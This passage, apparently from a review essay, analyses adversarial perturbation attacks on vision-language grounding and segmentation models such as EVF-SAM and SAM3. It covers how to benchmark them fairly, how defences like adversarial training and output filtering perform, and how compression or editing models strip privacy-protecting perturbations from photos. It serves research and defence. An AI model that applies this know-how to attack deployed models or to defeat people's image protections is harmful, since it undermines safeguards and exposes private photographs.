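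Chen and colleagues' results inadvertently show some of that variation. Their test of different budgets appears to repeat DMMI's rates on RefCOCOg from the main comparison. The row for their own method is identical to two decimal places, but the single-text rate differs by 1.0 points and the rates for the two SegPGD baselines differ by 1.0 and 1.3 points. Perhaps they reran the baselines and copied their own result.

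Differences of this size matter when the claimed gain is small. Perturbing the text raised ASR@30 on EVF-SAM by 2.3 points on RefCOCO. Suppose the two attacks had different outcomes on 10% of held-out expressions. With n independent test cases, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about

1.96 · √(0.10 / n)

If each of the 750 images counted as one case, the margin of error would be 2.3 points, as large as the gain. If Chen and colleagues' 50,000 evaluations were spread evenly over three models and three datasets, each model-dataset pair would have about 5,600, and the margin would be 0.8 points. The true margin should lie between these figures, because expressions for the same image share a perturbation and their attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Sampling error cannot explain the 8.2-point gain on EVF-SAM2.

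Testing attacks on the same images and models can change how they rank. Wang, Ge and colleagues did this for more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers and found that some didn't beat established baselines. AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM averaged 36.3% and 32.3% success over thirteen classifiers and defences, while MI-FGSM, an older attack that adds little more than momentum to the iterated gradient attack, averaged 38.3%.

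### What a fair comparison would include

A fair comparison would use only queries that the model answers correctly on the clean image. It would include two baselines, random noise with the same perturbation budget and an attack on the image features that uses no query. Suppose noise breaks 3% of the answers, the query-free attack 60% and a new text-based attack 70%. The new attack is strong, but optimising with text has added at most ten percentage points over the query-free attack. Without that baseline, a reader might attribute nearly all of the 70% to the text.

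Every attack should get the same amount of computation rather than the same number of steps. A multi-text attack with three proxy texts computes three gradients per step, so a single-text attack should get 300 steps for every 100 of the multi-text attack. The same problem arises with some attacks on classifiers, such as EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from several nearby images at each step. Ten of its steps take several times as much computation as ten steps of MI-FGSM. The experimenter should also tune each baseline's step size on separate images and show how success grows with computation, because the comparison is unfair if a baseline is still improving when its run ends.

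Success rates on held-out queries for the same object should be reported separately from those on queries for other objects. Suppose an attack computed with "the cup left of the laptop" succeeds on 60% of rewordings and 10% of queries for other objects. If the test contains two rewordings for each query about another object, the pooled rate is 43%. If it contains one rewording for every two queries about other objects, the pooled rate is 27%. The attack is the same in both cases, so the pooled rate can differ between datasets just because annotators wrote more descriptions per object in one of them.

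For each query, the experimenter should record whether the model marked the right object, marked another object, returned a small remnant or returned nothing. Readers could then calculate the success rates for suppression and misdirection. For SAM3, the test also needs noun phrases that name objects absent from the image.

To estimate uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole images with all their queries, and compare attacks on the same images. A universal perturbation also needs several independent training runs, and every baseline should get as many runs as the new attack.

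## What weakens these attacks, and can they protect private images?

Training the image encoder on perturbed images weakens these attacks with modest drawbacks, while the less demanding defences tried on SAM3 either damage the model or barely help. Several researchers also propose using adversarial perturbations to stop models from reading personal photographs. Any defence that works against the attacks also weakens this protection, because anyone who wants to search a protected photograph can use it.

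### Asking in several wordings

If an attack depends on the wording of the query, querying the model with several wordings should defeat it. Wang and colleagues tried this on SAM3 against their universal perturbation, UCD. For the query "cup", the defence also runs the queries "a photo of cup", "all cup" and "the visible cup". It then matches masks that cover the same object, averages their scores and keeps the object if the average exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5.

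With this defence, mask AP fell from 59.4 to 16.6 on clean images and from 18.7 to 2.0 on attacked images. SAM3 therefore does worse on clean images with the defence than on attacked images without it. The gap between clean and attacked scores shrinks from 40.7 points to 14.5, but only because the clean score is already so low. The attack now removes 88% of the clean score, up from 68%.

The averaging is the likely cause. SAM3 is meant to take a short noun phrase, and "a photo of cup" may make it search for a photograph instead of a cup. Suppose the red cup scores 0.86 for "cup" but 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for the other three phrasings. The average is 0.47, so SAM3 misses a cup that it easily found with the original query. Keeping any object found with at least one phrasing would have kept the cup, but it could also increase false detections. If SAM3 wrongly found a match for 5% of phrases naming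 absent objects, using four phrasings could raise the error rate to as much as 20%.

Wang and colleagues don't report results for that rule, so their experiment is weak evidence about rephrasing itself. Their four phrasings also share a noun, so a perturbation that stops SAM3 from recognising cups would probably defeat them all. A phrasing with a different noun, such as "mug", would have been a better test. Rephrasing may work better against Chen and colleagues' image-specific attack on EVF-SAM2, because that attack often fails on new queries.

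In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried changing LLaVA's prompt. They told the model that the image was or might be perturbed, or put random characters or sentences before the question. Earlier work had found that such changes helped against a weaker attack, but they helped only marginally against a stronger one. The question stayed the same, so this doesn't test real rephrasing either.

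### Retraining the head and filtering the output

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SAM3's grounding head, which combines the image features with the phrase, on a mixture of clean and UCD-perturbed images. They left the image and text encoders unchanged. For video, they tried a filter that keeps an object only if its median score over several frames stays above the threshold and its mask overlaps enough with the previous one. Mask AP was:

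| Defence | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned head, original perturbation | 59.4 | 60.6 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned head, retrained perturbation | 59.4 | 60.6 | – | 32.3 |
| Video filter, first of 15 frames attacked | 47.5 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 28.9 |
| Video filter, first 14 of 15 frames attacked | 53.9 | 38.3 | 43.6 | 37.2 |

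Fine-tuning preserved performance on clean images but recovered only two points under the original attack, even though the head had been trained on images with UCD perturbations. On cgF1, which also covers queries for absent objects, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse under attack than the original model (17.2 against 20.5).

In the second row, Wang and colleagues optimised a new perturbation against the fine-tuned model, but oddly it did less damage than the old one. An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse the old perturbation, so a properly adaptive attack should leave at most 20.8 AP. The 32.3 AP shows that the new optimisation failed to find a good perturbation, perhaps because it was too short or started badly. It doesn't show that the model had become robust. A better test would start from the old perturbation as well as from several random ones, run for longer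 and report the lowest AP.

The video scores cover only the clean frames that follow the attacked ones. The filter narrows the gap between clean and attacked videos, but SAM3 again does worse on clean videos with the filter than on attacked videos without it. UCD does much of its damage by making masks disappear, and the filter can only remove masks, so it can repair little of the damage.

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that two defences against AdvPCS reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. One corrupts the image by spattering it with simulated droplets or changing its colour saturation. As the corruption grew, mean IoU on clean images fell from about 70% to 40%, while on attacked images it stayed below 15%. Neither corruption is meant to remove a perturbation, so milder processing designed to do so might still work. The other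 defence, pruning, deletes some of the model's weights. With 60% of them gone, mean IoU on clean images was below 5%, too low for the model to be useful.

### Training the image encoder

Fine-tuning the head leaves the encoder as fragile as before, and an attack on the encoder can harm many queries at once. *VEAttack* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the image encoder and no query. With a budget of 2/255, it lowered the accuracy of ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to find objects, from 48.2% to 27.1% on RefCOCO's validation set.

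Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by attacking the model during training and teaching it to resist. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the objective of one such method, FARE, which starts from an ordinary CLIP encoder g₀ and looks for

min over g of Σ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖ g₀(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ + δᵢ) ‖², with the sum over all training images

For each image, the inner step runs the query-free attack on image features, finding the perturbation that moves them furthest from the original encoder's clean features. The outer step trains the new encoder g to reduce that distance. The formula contains no text, so any stability the encoder gains should help whether the query is "the red cup" or "the laptop". TeCoA, an older method, does use text, training the encoder to keep matching perturbed images with the right descriptions.

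Both methods have been through a test on grounding. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, applied them to ALBEF for one pass over the training data and ran three white-box attacks on RefCOCO+. The table gives accuracy in percent under whichever attack did the most damage, with a budget of 4/255:

| Training | Test A, clean | Test A, attacked | Test B, clean | Test B, attacked |
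|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 31.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| FARE | 64.2 | 50.6 | 44.7 | 39.0 |

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training roughly halves the damage from attacks and lowers scores on clean images by one or two points. The attacks may not have been at full strength, though, because plain PGD did more damage to the undefended model than a version that tunes its own step size, which is normally at least as strong. The attack budget was also only 4/255, while Chen and colleagues allow 16/255. Tian and colleagues don't report testing an altered image with a second expression, so the effect of adversarial training on transfer across queries remains unmeasured.

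Their own text-side defence measures how much attention function words such as "the" and "of" direct to each part of the image, and subtracts this from the attention of the whole query. They report that it cuts the success of attacks that steer ALBEF to a chosen box by more than 90%, but those attacks had little effect even without the defence. On test A, the stronger version of PGD raised the rate at which ALBEF picked the attacker's box from 10.4% to 20.4%. With the defence, the rate rose from 11.5% to 13.3%.

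The list of function words also includes "above", "under" and "between", which are essential to queries such as "the cup under the shelf". RefCOCO+ bans location words, so it is a poor test for any harm the defense does to such queries. In retrieval with TCL, an attack that ignored the function words succeeded 86% of the time against the defended model, compared with 82% against the original.

Larger gains come from encoders that train on perturbed images from the start. Malik and colleagues put several encoders into LLaVA and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. With ordinary CLIP, average accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.6% to zero. With FARE it fell from 48.5% to 14.2%, and with an encoder adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, from 51.9% to 25.9%. Adversarially training the language side as well raised that last encoder's accuracy under attack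 to 30.2%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training left accuracy under attack at zero and cut clean accuracy to 36.5%. That fits the weak result of fine-tuning SAM3's head, since in both cases the later parts of the model depended on features that the encoder had already lost.

These tests cover captions and questions, not boxes, masks or clicks. On questions that require reading words in an image, accuracy without an attack fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE, though only to 39.0% with the web-trained encoder. Such a drop could also hurt performance on screenshots, where a model that can't read a small label will struggle to click the right button. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that a robust version of CLIP usually did worse than the ordinary one on natural variations of images, in tests that included segmentation.

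### Protecting a private photograph

Chen and colleagues argue that their perturbations stop segmentation models from extracting sensitive content from personal images. Their best rates are for cases where the owner knows exactly which model the snooper will use. At those rates, between one and two of every ten new queries on RefCOCO would still return a substantial mask on EVF-SAM, and six or seven would on EVF-SAM2. They report no tests with compressed or resized images, and they leave attacks on unseen models to future work.

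Compression can weaken these attacks, and most websites recompress uploaded photographs. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If a perturbation adds a fine pattern of strength 9 to a smooth block and the step is 40, the strength rounds to zero and the pattern is lost. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that JPEG removes 60% to 80% of the protective signal from three earlier schemes for stopping people from training image generators on someone's face. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't simply include JPEG in the optimisation. *MetaCloak-JPEG* gets around this by rounding as usual when it computes the image and treating rounding as if it changed nothing when it computes the gradient.

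Other schemes survive compression better. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) protects photographs against models that guess where a photo was taken. Lowering the JPEG quality from 95 to 75 barely affected the protection, and even quality 50 weakened it only slightly. *DP^2-VL* (2026), which protects collections of photographs against models fine-tuned on them, kept part of its effect under compression but lost more at quality 50 than at 75. A grounding perturbation could fall anywhere in this range. None of these results covers resizing, so its effect is even less certain.

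The best evidence for protection across unseen models comes from CloakDiff, a method from Lu, Li and colleagues' *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026). CloakDiff rebuilds the photograph with an image generator, steers its CLIP features towards those of a different picture, and hides a copy of the original inside for the owner to recover. Across three models asked to infer sex, income, education, occupation and marital status, the average score fell from 0.31 to 0.19, a reduction of about 41%, slightly less than the 45% stated in the paper. Qwen2.5-VL still scored 0.36 on education, down from 0.52.

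So the protection makes such guesses less reliable but doesn't prevent them. Its effect on captions is also partial. On MS-COCO photographs, BLIP's captions before and after protection had a word overlap of 78 out of 100, although InternVL's had only 47. Compression, reduced colour depth and a denoising method called DiffPure barely weakened the effect on captions from BLIP and LLaVA. None of the tests involved locating anything in an image.

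A determined snooper has better tools than these. Pleimling, Abdullah and Balde (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, used ordinary image-editing models with a simple text prompt to remove the protection from pictures. This worked in eight case studies covering six schemes, outperforming specialised attacks. Those schemes guard against deepfakes and the copying of artistic styles, and the study predates CloakDiff. But a snooper who only wants to find the red cup doesn't need the original pixels, so a cleaned copy that keeps the objects in place would be enough.

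Even random noise can help the snooper. When Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked images before giving them to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, performance rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise still worked when the attacker had prepared for it by optimising over many noisy copies, but not when the attacker fully knew the defence. The owner of a photograph rarely has that knowledge, because the snooper chooses how to process the photograph after it is online.

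The snooper also chooses the model. UCD did as much damage to SAM3.1 as to SAM3, so protection may outlast a minor update, but perturbations usually do much less damage to models with a different design. Chen and colleagues could use the images they already have to test whether perturbations made for EVF-SAM still work on its successor, EVF-SAM2. An owner can't add a new perturbation to copies that others have downloaded, and a future model with an adversarially trained encoder might work on those copies even if the snooper doesn't clean them first.

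Imperfect protection is more useful against mass scraping than against someone targeting one person. A company that runs one model over millions of scraped photographs is unlikely to try a second wording on each, so a perturbation that blocks half the answers would keep a lot of information out of its database. Someone searching one person's photographs can keep rewording the query until it works.
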